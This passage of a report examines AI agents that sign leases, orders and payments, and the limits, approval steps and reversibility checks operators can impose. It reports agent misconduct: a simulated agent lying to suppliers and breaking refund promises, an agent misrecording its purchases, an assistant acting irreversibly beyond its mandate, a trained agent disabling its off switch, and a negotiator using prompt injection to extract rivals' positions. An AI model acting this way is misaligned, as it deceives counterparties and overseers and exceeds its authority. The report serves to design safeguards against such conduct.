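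| Shop staff | Luna chose them, and Andon Labs employs them | Ending their employment lawfully |
| Stock | Luna | Returning it or reselling it, probably at a loss |
| Art on consignment | Luna, with the artists | Usually returning whatever has not sold |

Consignment is a good contract to leave to an agent. The shop normally pays the artist only after a work sells, so if Luna misjudges what customers want, the shop loses some wall space and the artist takes the work home.

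Luna's ordinary orders went less well. It bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. It kept ordering candles. The smiley-face logo on some of the shop's branded clothes and mugs printed as a plain circle. Luna also scheduled staff so badly that the shop had to close for three days. The OECD incident entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) records an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error.

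The dismissal in August was less independent than the headlines suggested. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. If an operator wrote a limit on lease length into an agent's notes, the agent could lose track of it in the same way.

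Andon Labs employs the staff itself and guarantees their pay so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. A person therefore has to act before any dismissal by Luna takes effect, which gives the company a chance to stop it. If Luna's own account is right, its stock orders have no such check.

### The shop after five months

By September 2026 the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to an SFGate reporter's account in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. The shop had lost $13,000 within about two weeks of opening, when Luna was predicting a profit in three months. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that the founders thought this unlikely.

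The balance on the shop's screens is a poor guide to what closing would cost. If Andon Labs closed the shop six months into the lease, $225,000 of rent would remain, almost four times Luna's $60,000 budget. A new tenant could reduce the amount owed, which under California law would also depend partly on the lease. The shop's lead employee, Felix Johnson, told Axios that the backers would pay the rent and running costs for three years. That means Luna can fail without losing the premises, so the experiment won't show what an agent does when it can't pay its landlord.

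In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna said it had considered renting space at the back of the shop to another business. Such a deal could require the landlord's consent, and the tenant might want to stay after the experiment ended.

One shop is enough to show that an agent can make these commitments and what kinds of mistakes it makes, but not to estimate how often it fails, especially since Andon Labs set the shop up to find out what goes wrong. The SFGate reporter also wrote that people still had to approve Luna's decisions, which is hard to reconcile with Luna's own post. The two accounts could both be true if Luna can order greeting cards alone but needs a person's approval to dismiss someone.

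Andon Labs divided the work the same way for a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported that the company signed the lease and then handed the café to an agent called Mona. Mona set up the electricity and internet contracts, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, and secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating.

Mona's mistaken food orders received more attention. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff said they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. These orders are funny and cheap, and the café can eat or throw away the food. The electricity contract matters more because it would outlast the agent.

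### Vending machines and unpaid refunds

Andon Labs worked on vending machines before shops. For Project Vend, run with Anthropic, it installed a machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office and let an agent choose the stock, set the prices and deal with customers. Petersson said that after six months the machine was doing so well that it had become a bit boring (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He thinks agents do best in simple operations like this one, and finds cafés and shops messier because they involve contractors, staff and city regulators.

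A similar machine in *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom did much worse. Journalists talked the agent into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation 5, according to *Il Sole 24 Ore*. The loss came to only hundreds of dollars, but the journalists caused it through persuasion alone, without a software fault or a bad forecast.

In a simulated vending business, an agent promised customers refunds that it never issued, Daily Sabah reported. It also lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get better terms. A real customer might be able to enforce such a refund promise. Air Canada had to compensate Jake Moffatt for its chatbot's false information about a discount, and an explicit promise of a refund could be easier to enforce.

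The lies to suppliers could do more harm. A supplier that agreed to a low price because of a false statement may have grounds to set the contract aside for misrepresentation, or to claim damages. The operator could then lose the good bargains its agent made while remaining bound by the bad ones.

Another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, had trouble keeping records. About 25 journalists at *Fortune* asked it to buy supplies for a conference and tried to break it. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. The supplies arrived just in time. An operator that relied on notes like these to find its open contracts would look for some that did not exist, and a manager who noticed a missing delivery might buy the same goods twice.

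Vendo was better at refusing improper requests. An editor used Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead, naming senior staff, to support a request, and Vendo rejected it. Vendo also refused when a journalist asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. That refusal was reasonable because the journalist was using the service, not operating it. The test would have revealed more about corrigibility if Andon Labs had given the order.

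### Agents that negotiate with suppliers

Large companies use agents for much bigger purchases. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators that handle more supplier deals than a human team could, and the terms are binding, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). This trade publication's summary supports the claim that companies already let agents close supply contracts, but it does not establish how long those contracts last, how often people review them, or what happens when an agent makes a mistake.

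The evidence on how agents reach a deal is better. A study led by Jared Curhan of MIT and Michelle Vaccaro ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents from over 40 countries. Warm agents consistently did better than ruthless ones, partly because other agents ended talks with opponents that tried only to win. The overall winner, NegoMate, reasoned through a written plan before each of its nearly 400 negotiations.

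One successful agent, Inject+Voss, used *prompt injection*, which means slipping instructions into a message so that the other side's model follows them. It tricked opposing agents into revealing their private negotiating positions. If a supplier did this to the retailer's agent, the agent might reveal the highest price it could pay, and the supplier would then ask for that price. The contract would look ordinary, so to allege fraud, the retailer would need to have kept the messages, and somebody would have to read them.

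The study measured whether the agents reached deals, how much value they created, and how satisfied the other side was. These are sensible measures for a negotiator, but they leave out whether the buyer still wants the goods six months later, which is what matters to a retailer with a faulty forecast. A skilled negotiator using that forecast would get an excellent price but still commit the retailer to buying 1,000 units a month that it doesn't need.

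### Lobstar Wilde's transfer

A mistaken payment can be harder to reverse than a mistaken contract. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built a cryptocurrency agent called Lobstar Wilde to manage and give away its own *memecoin*, a type of cryptocurrency that usually starts as a joke. In February 2026, a user on X asked the agent for four SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. The agent sent the user about 52,439,000 of its memecoin tokens instead of the intended 52,439 (Sikder, 2026, *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*).

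The intended gift was worth about $250. The tokens actually sent were worth about $250,000 at the market price, but the recipient reportedly sold them for only about $40,000. Few people were offering to buy, and a large sale would have pushed the price down. Lobstar Wilde would have had the same trouble selling them, so $40,000 may be the fairer estimate of its loss.

Sikder attributes the transfer to a coding error. Sending 1,000 times the intended number does suggest a misplaced decimal point or confused units. But Sikder also reports that the agent sent its entire holding, about 5% of all the tokens, and a decimal error would produce exactly that amount only by coincidence. The agent might instead have lost track of its balance, perhaps after a restart, and given away everything while meaning to send a small part. A check on units would catch a misplaced decimal but could miss a forgotten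 balance. A waiting period for large transfers would have given someone a chance to catch either error.

Lobstar Wilde's transfer was a gift, so it is weak evidence about when a contract binds, but it shows how an operator's position changes after a transfer. When the retailer discovers its mistaken lease, it still holds most of the rent and the landlord has to ask for it, whereas Lobstar Wilde's operator would have to ask for the tokens back. The law often requires people to return money they received by mistake, but the sender may have to identify the recipient, sue, and hope that something is left to recover.

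Quoine could reverse its mistaken trades because it ran the exchange and controlled the accounts. In an ordinary blockchain transfer, no operator can take funds back from the recipient's wallet, and Sikder found no indication that anyone had reversed this one. Lobstar Wilde kept offering people on X about $500 worth of tokens for completing tasks.

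## Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

Nobody could take back the tokens that Lobstar Wilde gave away, so the transfer could only have been stopped before it ran. An operator cannot check every call in advance, and most are harmless, so the operator needs software that estimates, before a call runs, whether anyone could undo the result. Researchers have built several such checks, but these checks work better for files and databases than for contracts.

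### Labels on tools

The simplest check relies on the labels that toolmakers attach to their tools. Under the Model Context Protocol, software should assume that an unlabeled tool may destroy something and may not be safe to call again. Software should also distrust labels from unknown sources, because a dishonest toolmaker can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files.

In practice, the labels change very little. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no labels on 1,626 of 2,766 tools. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced what happens to a tool call in 41 popular open-source programs that run agents or help developers build them. In 39 of the programs, marking a tool as destructive made no difference, and 32 had no approval step by default.

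Yao and colleagues also paired destructive tools with 25 of the programs and found that 60.7% of the pairs would run without anyone's approval. If every program followed the protocol's cautious defaults, that share would fall to 5.4%. However, among tools that only looked destructive, the share of pairs that interrupt someone with a question would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

The labels also cannot describe a remedy, as Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. A tool that books refundable hotel rooms could carry the same labels as one that buys non-refundable flights.

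### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a finer scale called Reversibility Classes. Each class describes what it would take to recover if the call succeeded exactly as requested.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example from their registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | Reading a database |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | Committing a code change |
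| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a bounded and knowable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Closing a browser tab |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would work | Never act without approval | Overwriting database records |

An action counts as R1 only if it meets three requirements:

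- a full record of the earlier state exists
- the party responsible for the action can restore that state without anyone else's help
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state

An agent's edit to a private file can be undone if the software saves a copy first. Deleting a public post does not fully undo publishing it, because people may already have read it. An operator cannot fully undo a signed lease, because the landlord has to agree to cancel it and also has a copy. Restoring the agent from an earlier checkpoint would not change either fact.

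To classify a call, the software looks up the tool in a registry and applies any rules about the details of the request. For instance, a file-editing tool gets a lower class when the agent requests only a preview. If a call has several effects, the most serious one determines the class. An unrecognised call counts as R4 unless labels from a trusted toolmaker support a lower class.

By default, the software asks for approval for actions classed R2 or higher and leaves R0 and R1 to the operator's existing permissions. An operator can lower an action's class by saving the earlier state before each call, unless the call discloses something to outsiders.

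### How the classes performed

The registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers, with 333 rated R0 (they change nothing) and 115 rated R4, the highest class. More than half of the tools that change anything are therefore rated R4. Waghmare and Sufi drafted these ratings with AI assistance and do not present them as a measure of how often real actions are irreversible.

Sufi then reviewed a sample of the tools and rated 148. The ratings matched the registry in 75 cases, and 67 of the 73 mismatches put the tool in a higher class. Agreement was worst for the 31 tools that the registry rated R1, or restorable. Sufi agreed about one and rated the other 30 as harder to undo. This is worrying because R1 is the highest class that passes without a new approval request. But the review was not independent, because an AI proposed most of the ratings and Sufi, a co-author, approved them in batches.

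Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on two public benchmarks. In 949 of the runs, the benchmark had planted malicious instructions in material the agent would read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of those.

They compared two ways of deciding when to ask for approval. A plain read/write rule requires approval for any call that changes something. Their *session guard* uses the classes and also tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the guard raises to R4 any call that could send data to a destination the operator has not approved.

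| | Read/write rule | Session guard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that would have needed approval, out of 29 | 18 | 29 |
| Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs | 1,895 | 1,904 |

The guard's eleven additional catches came with nine more requests, and all eleven depend on one choice about how to model web browsing. A request for a web page can leak private data, for example inside the web address, so the guard treats it as a possible disclosure. When the researchers counted web requests as ordinary reading instead, the guard caught 18 of the 29, the same as the simple rule. The comparison is therefore better evidence for watching what an agent reads than for having five classes. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents on another risk of reading, using tasks in which looking at something permanently removes an option they need.

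Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge other limits and do not claim that the guard reduces harm in real use. The recordings come from a single model, and replaying them cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal or whether a person would have refused.

Their recovery experiments are more relevant to contracts. In one, somebody edited a file after the agent had changed it, and restoring the copy saved before the agent's change erased the later edit every time. In another, the agent created a database table and somebody else added a row. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the other person's work. Even an undo that fully reverses the agent's action can harm someone who relied on that action. For example, cancelling an order could harm a supplier that had already hired staff to fill it.

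### Compensating actions

When an exact undo is impossible, software can sometimes run a compensating action. The idea comes from databases, where a long transaction can hold up shorter ones by keeping resources busy. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga. The database system then guarantees that either every step finishes or compensating transactions "amend a partial execution".

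*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to AI agents by pairing each step with a compensating step. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for the earlier ones in reverse order. In the paper's travel example, an agent books a flight to Berlin, a hotel there and a train to Cologne. If the train booking fails, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. The compensating step for the flight is to cancel it "with applicable fees", so the process can lose money even when it works as designed.

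Trofimov and Novikov give an example in which compensation fails. An agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. The total exceeds the budget, so the system cancels the hotel, but the flight turns out to be non-refundable. The agent could have avoided this by checking both prices before booking either.

They also describe *phantom compensation*, in which an agent withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it, but what the supplier did still stands. None of the six recent systems they compare can control how outsiders react. Holding the offer back until everything else is certain would avoid the problem, but a negotiating agent can't learn how the other side will respond without making an offer.

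A saga alone would not have helped the retailer, because it starts compensating only when a step fails. All three signatures succeeded, but the forecast was wrong.

### Searching for a way back

Another approach is to look for the compensating steps before allowing the action. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, start from a hand-written list of which tools reverse which others. When an agent proposes a call, their software searches the list for a sequence of steps that would undo it and gives each step a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse gets the full weight *w*, which reflects the list-writer's confidence in it. A step that only compensates scores lower:

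score = *w* × (1 − loss)

An irreversible step scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software blocks the call if the sequence's score is below 0.80. For example, a step with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 scores 0.855 and passes. With a loss of 0.20, it scores 0.76, and the software blocks the call. The loss is a fixed number for a category such as "cancellation fee", so a $50 fee and a $50,000 fee could get the same score.

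Kang and colleagues tested the method with six models in three simulated customer-service settings. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations. Four models did better at airline tasks, but five did worse in retail, where the software often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may legitimately have wanted. In retail, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

Even the airline gains may not come from the search. When the researchers allowed only exact inverses, the software blocked nearly every change because the airline list contained none. The gain was still 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 for the full method. Such a strict rule would protect a leasing agent's operator from bad leases by blocking all leases. The researchers also acknowledge that task scores do not measure how much harm the software prevented.

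### Penalising an agent for closing off options

An older line of research tries to train caution into the agent itself. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by collecting rewards, and it may break things on the way if the reward doesn't mention them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

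total reward = *r* − β × *d*

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures the side effects and β sets their weight. The simplest penalty depends on whether the agent could still return to an earlier state. Any irreversible action raises this penalty to its maximum, so it gives an agent that has broken one vase no reason to avoid breaking more.

*Relative reachability* fixes this by counting how many options the agent has lost:

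*d* = average over all states *s* of max(R(*s′*; *s*) − R(*sₜ*; *s*), 0)

*R* measures how easily the agent can reach state *s*. The current state is *sₜ*, and *s′* is the baseline it is compared with. Suppose a world has four states, all reachable from the baseline. If we ignore travel time, *d* is 3/4 for an action that leaves only one state reachable and 1/4 for an action that closes off only one.

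The choice of baseline strongly affected what the agent did. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the present with the starting state, their agent took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, since eating is irreversible. When they compared the present with a world in which the agent had never acted, it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. They avoided both problems by comparing the present with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. In a separate test with the never-acted baseline, some versions of the penalty led the agent to disable its own off switch.

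Krakovna and colleagues could calculate the exact penalty only in tiny grid worlds, because the calculation compares every state with every other. They also point out that the penalty ignores the cost of getting back to a state, which is a serious gap for contracts. If the states describe the retailer's premises but not its bank balance, the lease counts as reversible even though leaving it costs $78,000. A later measure, *attainable utility*, compares how well the agent could still pursue a range of goals, so it could in principle reflect the lost money.

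Recent work has moved from grid worlds to agents that call tools. Kovalenko and Redchych (*Small agents should know what their tools do*, 2026) trained small language models to ask before any call that deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. They class sending an e-mail as destructive because the recipient may have read it, even though sending only adds a message to the mailbox. By that definition, signing a lease is clearly destructive.

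The training worked well on familiar tools, but the habit of asking carried over only partly to new ones. The models had partly learned to associate asking with particular tool names, and describing each tool's effects helped only a little. An operator that connects its agent to a new signature service should therefore not rely on training alone to make the agent ask.

### The retailer's three signatures

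Waghmare and Sufi classify tool calls, not contracts, so applying their scale to the retailer takes some judgement. They put any intended delivery of content to an outsider in R4, so all three signed documents belong there. The table also shows a more lenient rating based only on what it would take to get out of each contract.

| Contract | Counting delivery to an outsider | Looking only at the way out | Reason for the lenient rating |
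|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | R4 | R3 | The retailer needs a new tenant or the landlord's consent |
| Currency forward | R4 | R2 | An opposite trade neutralises it |
| Supply order | R4 | R3 | The retailer has to find buyers for the goods |

The R2 rating for the forward is generous. The retailer knows which trade would undo the forward, but the cost of that trade has no firm upper limit when the agent signs. The rating therefore makes sense only if somebody watches the exchange rate.

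The strict rating would have held all three contracts for approval, which is what the retailer needed. But it would also hold an e-mail asking a landlord whether some premises are available, and a manager who approves dozens of such messages a day may well approve the lease along with them. The operator needs more information to tell these cases apart, starting with the length of the contract, because a one-month lease and a ten-year lease are both rated R4, much as one broken vase and a hundred got the same penalty.

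Rules in the registry can depend on the details of a tool call, but a signature tool may receive only a document, with the length of the lease stated somewhere in the text. The operator could require the agent to supply the end date and notice period as separate fields. Other software should then check those fields against the document, since the agent could fill them in wrongly.

The class also doesn't reflect how much leaving would cost. A forward for €100,000,000 gets the same rating as the retailer's forward for €1,000,000. The retailer's lease would be R3 in both Texas and New York, although only the Texas landlord would have to look for a new tenant. An operator therefore has to set limits on money and time separately.

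Finally, R3 can mean that undoing an action requires another person's cooperation, but it doesn't indicate whether that person will cooperate. A landlord with a better tenant waiting might release the retailer without charge, while another might insist on all 36 months. The counterparty can also change how reversible an action is after the agent has taken it. The retailer can usually withdraw its offer until the landlord signs. Waghmare and Sufi's registry has an optional field for an undo window like this, but no operator can know beforehand how long the window will last.

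## Limiting what an agent may sign

Under Rule 15c3-5, American brokers must automatically block orders that exceed preset limits. An operator can apply similar limits to its agent's contracts. Software outside the agent should enforce them, because an agent can lose track of a written rule, as Luna, an agent managing a shop, did with its own attendance policy. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore regulator IMDA, likewise recommends that, for riskier actions, organisations block a tool instead of telling the agent not to use it.

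### A maximum binding period

The easiest limit to set is on a contract's length. If the retailer's software refused any contract that binds the retailer for more than 12 months, it would reject the 36-month lease. It would still accept a 12-month lease at the same rent, and leaving that lease could cost at most 12 × $8,000 = $96,000, a third of the $288,000 for the 36-month lease.

The software has to measure the length of a contract up to the first date the retailer can leave. A 36-month lease with a break at month 12 would therefore pass, but the break is useless if nobody gives notice in time, so the software should put the notice deadline in a manager's calendar when the agent signs.

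A limit on a contract's length does not limit its value. The forward and the supply order both last 12 months and would pass, but so would a 12-month forward for €100,000,000. A landlord may also charge more for a short lease or refuse to grant one. If the business needs premises for years, a person should sign the lease, as the founders of Andon Labs did.

### An exit-cost budget

To control size, the software can add up what it would cost to leave every open contract. It refuses a new one unless

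exit cost of open contracts + exit cost of the new contract ≤ budget

If each order costs $3,000 to exit, a $60,000 budget for exit costs lets the agent have 20 orders open. At five orders a day, it reaches that limit after four days. If a fault goes unnoticed for 20 days, exiting the resulting orders costs $60,000 instead of the $300,000 it would cost without the budget.

The table tests each of the retailer's three contracts against an empty $60,000 budget.

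| Contract | Expected exit cost at signing | Passes? | Exit cost under stress | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | $78,000 | No | $288,000 | No |
| Currency forward | Little more than the bank's charge | Yes | $110,000 | No |
| Supply order | $72,000 | No | $240,000 | No |

The forward passes the first test because the retailer could reverse it on the day of signing at almost the same rate. It fails when the software applies a 10% fall in the euro. Each euro could then lose 11 cents, so the largest forward that fits the budget is about €545,000.

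The result depends on the size of the fall tested. A 5% fall would cost the retailer $55,000, and the full €1,000,000 forward would pass. That test would be too mild, since the euro fell by about 16% in 2022. The budget can also be too strict and block a trade that reduces risk. If the retailer already owes a supplier €1,000,000, the forward protects it from a rise in the euro, and a manager should be able to approve the trade.

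The agent must not supply the exit cost figures. The retailer's agent expected to sell all 1,000 units a month, so it would have estimated the supply order's exit cost at zero. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), which proposes similar accounting for groups of agents, adds that a compromised tool could misstate what type of action it is taking and so reduce the charge.

Agents that share a budget can also exceed it by signing at about the same time. If two agents each see $5,000 left and each sign an order with an exit cost of $3,000, together they exceed the limit by $1,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a system that prevents this by reserving the amount before it sends a payment. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) deals with actions whose outcome is uncertain, for instance because the connection failed. Its system keeps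 the amount charged to the budget until it has proof that the action settled or never took effect, or it retires the amount permanently. In Zhu and Wang's tests, this kept agents within budget through crashes, retries and duplicate messages.

A tight budget will sometimes stop an agent that is working properly. If an agent places five $3,000 orders a day and each stays open for 10 days, it needs a budget of 5 × 10 × $3,000 = $150,000. With $60,000, it would have to stop on the fifth day. It is safer to return an order's amount to the budget only after the goods have sold or somebody has checked that they are selling. If the operator returns it as soon as the goods arrive, a faulty agent could fill a warehouse with unwanted stock, $60,000 at a time.

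### A cap on contracts between reviews

Since the exit-cost estimates may be wrong, the operator should also limit the number of contracts the agent may sign between reviews. If a budget allows 20 orders by assuming each costs $3,000 to exit, and the real figure is $6,000, exiting them all would cost $120,000. A cap of 10 contracts would limit that to $60,000.

The count should reset only when a person finishes a review. An ordinary limit of five orders a day resets every night, so it would have let the retailer's agent keep ordering for all 20 days. The reviewer should compare the orders with information the agent did not produce, such as last week's sales from the tills. A review that only checks whether the orders match the forecast will not catch a faulty forecast.

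If an agent places five orders a day, a cap of 10 orders means a review every two days, including weekends if the agent works then. The operator needs the budget as well as the cap, because the agent could commit the same amount through fewer, larger orders.

### No automatic renewal

A contract that renews automatically can last longer than the limit on length allows. The software should refuse 12-month contracts that renew for another year, or treat them as lasting 24 months. If a supplier insists on the renewal clause, the operator may be able to give notice of non-renewal on the day of signing.

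Automatic expiry may suit an order for candles, but it could also let the shop's insurance or electricity contract lapse. Somebody has to keep a list of contracts worth renewing and decide whether to renew each one before it ends.

### Linked contracts counted together

An agent could get around these limits by splitting a contract. Three consecutive 12-month leases on the same premises, all signed today, bind the retailer for 36 months, although each would pass alone. *SoK* (2026), a review of blockchain payments between agents, similarly notes that each payment can be valid while the series exceeds what the user intended, through repetition, splitting or timing. The software should therefore apply the limits to the combined total of contracts with the same counterparty or for the same premises or goods.

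Some systems for passing authority between agents rely on other software to add up total spending. *AIP* (2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which lets one agent give another a digital token with a spending ceiling. The ceiling applies to that token, and the token doesn't track total spending. An agent that gave ten others a ceiling of $10,000 each could therefore authorise $100,000, unless other software tracked the total. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a separate ceiling on irreversible effects. The agent cannot negotiate this ceiling, which can only fall as one agent passes work to another.

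Contracts can also be linked by a common cause. In an example from *The Irreversibility Budget*, fifty agents may each order up to $50,000 of supplies, while the company can tolerate $250,000 of exposure a day. If one price alert prompts every agent to place a $50,000 order, the total is $2,500,000, ten times what the company can tolerate. The retailer's lease, forward and supply order all depended on one forecast, so its software should test them together, at the full $638,000.

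This rule is the hardest to automate. The software can match suppliers' names and addresses, but a person has to identify which contracts depend on the same forecast. If the groups of contracts are too broad, the agent will soon be unable to sign anything.

### Authority that expires

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes a purchasing agent with a $20,000 limit. Partway through several days of negotiation, its manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. Because the agent checked its authority only at the start, it closes the deal above the new limit. The manager's only practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

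The software should check the agent's authority again immediately before each signature. It should also end that authority on a set date, so that a forgotten permission cannot last for years. IMDA gives an example from Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that uses an agent for its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a new authorisation with a ceiling equal to base salaries plus a margin. Hardware outside the agent blocks anything beyond it.

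When an agent's authority expires, the contracts it has already signed remain in force, and offers still waiting for an answer may too. If the agent sends a lease on Monday, loses its authority on Tuesday, and the landlord signs on Wednesday, the retailer probably has a lease. The software should void documents still awaiting a signature when the authority ends. The operator also has to accept that the agent will stop working if the person who renews its authority is on holiday.

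### Human approval above a threshold

Official guidance agrees that a person should approve some actions in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, recommends this for all high-impact actions. It advises organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to have designers or operators, never the agent, decide which ones need approval. IMDA suggests approval for irreversible actions, which it says include payments, and for actions that may create liability.

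The six agencies go further in their guidance, recommending that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. If the retailer followed this advice, its agent could look for premises, but a person would sign the lease.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests setting the threshold by monetary value. Exit cost is a better measure than price, because $12,000 of stock that the supplier will take back for free needs less scrutiny than a five-year service contract at $500 a month that can't be cancelled. With a threshold of $10,000 in stressed exit cost, all three of the retailer's contracts would go to a manager, but the $3,000 orders would not.

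A person should approve the specific contract as well as the task. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that tried to get its user into gym classes. It booked further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The user had asked for a booking but had not approved that way of getting one.

Approval fails when people stop reading the requests, and there can be many to read. The tests of reversibility classes produced about 1,900 requests in 1,209 harmless runs. IMDA suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes and how long they take to decide. Very few changes or very fast decisions may mean that reviewers are approving requests without reading them, although few changes could also mean that the agent's proposals are good. An operator could check by occasionally inserting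 a bad contract and seeing whether reviewers reject it.

Even a careful manager might have approved the retailer's lease if the approval request had shown only the agent's forecast. IMDA recommends keeping such requests short but making the risk clear. For a contract, the request should state the first exit date, the cost of exiting under stressed conditions, and a recent sales figure from another source.

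Approving one contract should not raise the agent's limits for the next. In an example from *Provable Authority*, a manager approves a payment too large for the agent to make alone, and the agent's limits of $5,000 and $25,000 stay the same. If nobody is available to approve a request, IMDA recommends refusing it. The operator will occasionally miss a good contract as a result.

### Telling counterparties about the limits

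Because of apparent authority, a limit may protect the operator only if the counterparty knows about it, so the operator should send a short written notice before negotiations begin. A retailer's notice, for example, could state that its agent cannot sign contracts longer than 12 months, that longer contracts need a named manager's approval, and how to confirm that approval.

The operator should not disclose every limit on the agent. A supplier who learns that the agent can spend $25,000 without approval has a reason to quote $24,900. The maximum contract length and the need for approval are safer to disclose than the budget.

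Notice will not help if it goes to an address that nobody reads. The retailer should keep proof of delivery. It can weaken the notice by repeatedly honouring contracts that exceed the limits, since counterparties may then reasonably believe the limits no longer apply.

### What payment mandates can express

Some payment standards let software communicate limits to a seller. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses *mandates*, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to do. Google is donating AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes security standards. Its chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, writes that Mastercard's Verifiable Intent would complement AP2 by giving sellers and banks evidence of what the user approved.

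When the user is absent, the agent works under an *open* mandate, which contains the user's conditions. Once it finds a purchase that meets them, the agent signs a *closed* mandate for that purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code to check the conditions, even if the seller also uses an AI agent. It also recommends the shortest expiry that leaves the agent enough time for its task. In one example from AP2's *Payment Mandate* specification, the agent may spend up to $200 within one hour.

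| Limit | Does AP2 provide for it? |
|---|---|
| Price of one purchase | Yes |
| Total spending | Yes, counting payments the agent has already authorised |
| Frequency and number of payments | Yes |
| Permitted sellers and goods | Yes |
| Expiry of the agent's authority | Yes |
| Length of the contract, renewal and exit cost | No |

AP2 therefore controls an agent's payments over time, but not the long-term commitments it signs. Suppose the retailer's mandate allows 12 monthly payments and a total of $100,000. The agent could sign the 36-month lease and pay the first year's rent, $96,000, without exceeding any limit. When the mandate runs out, the agent can no longer pay, but the retailer still owes $192,000.

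The payment company Dakota counts scheduled payments against an agent's budget before they go out, but it counts each one in the period when it falls due. A 36-month lease at $8,000 a month would therefore fit under a monthly cap of $10,000, even though the rent totals $288,000.

AP2 lacks limits on contract length and exit cost, probably because it is designed for shopping, but developers can add new types of condition. They could define a maximum binding period, for example, if the seller's signed order stated the contract's length in machine-readable form. Until such conditions are added, an operator has to enforce these limits in its own software. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a seller who is unsure about a purchase can also send it back to the user for confirmation.

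### Hold windows and Compound's seven days

A hold window delays an agent's signature so that people have time to cancel a contract that has passed every other check. An operator can impose one on its own agent without anyone's permission. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends clearance periods, during which either side can stop a deal before it takes effect, but these depend on rules that both sides share. They suit a marketplace that several companies have joined, but not a landlord who receives a lease by e-mail.

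A hold window can backfire if it also delays the order to stop. Compound is a cryptocurrency lending service, and holders of its COMP token vote on changes to its code. In 2021, every change required a review, a vote and a final delay, which together took seven days, according to the Tally Newsletter. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that the final delay was meant to prevent anyone from rushing malicious code through.

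On September 29, a change took effect with a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than they were due. Several people had vetted the change and nobody had voted against it, but nobody caught the error during the delay before it took effect. Within hours of the bug's discovery, somebody proposed switching off the payments, but that proposal had to go through the same process.

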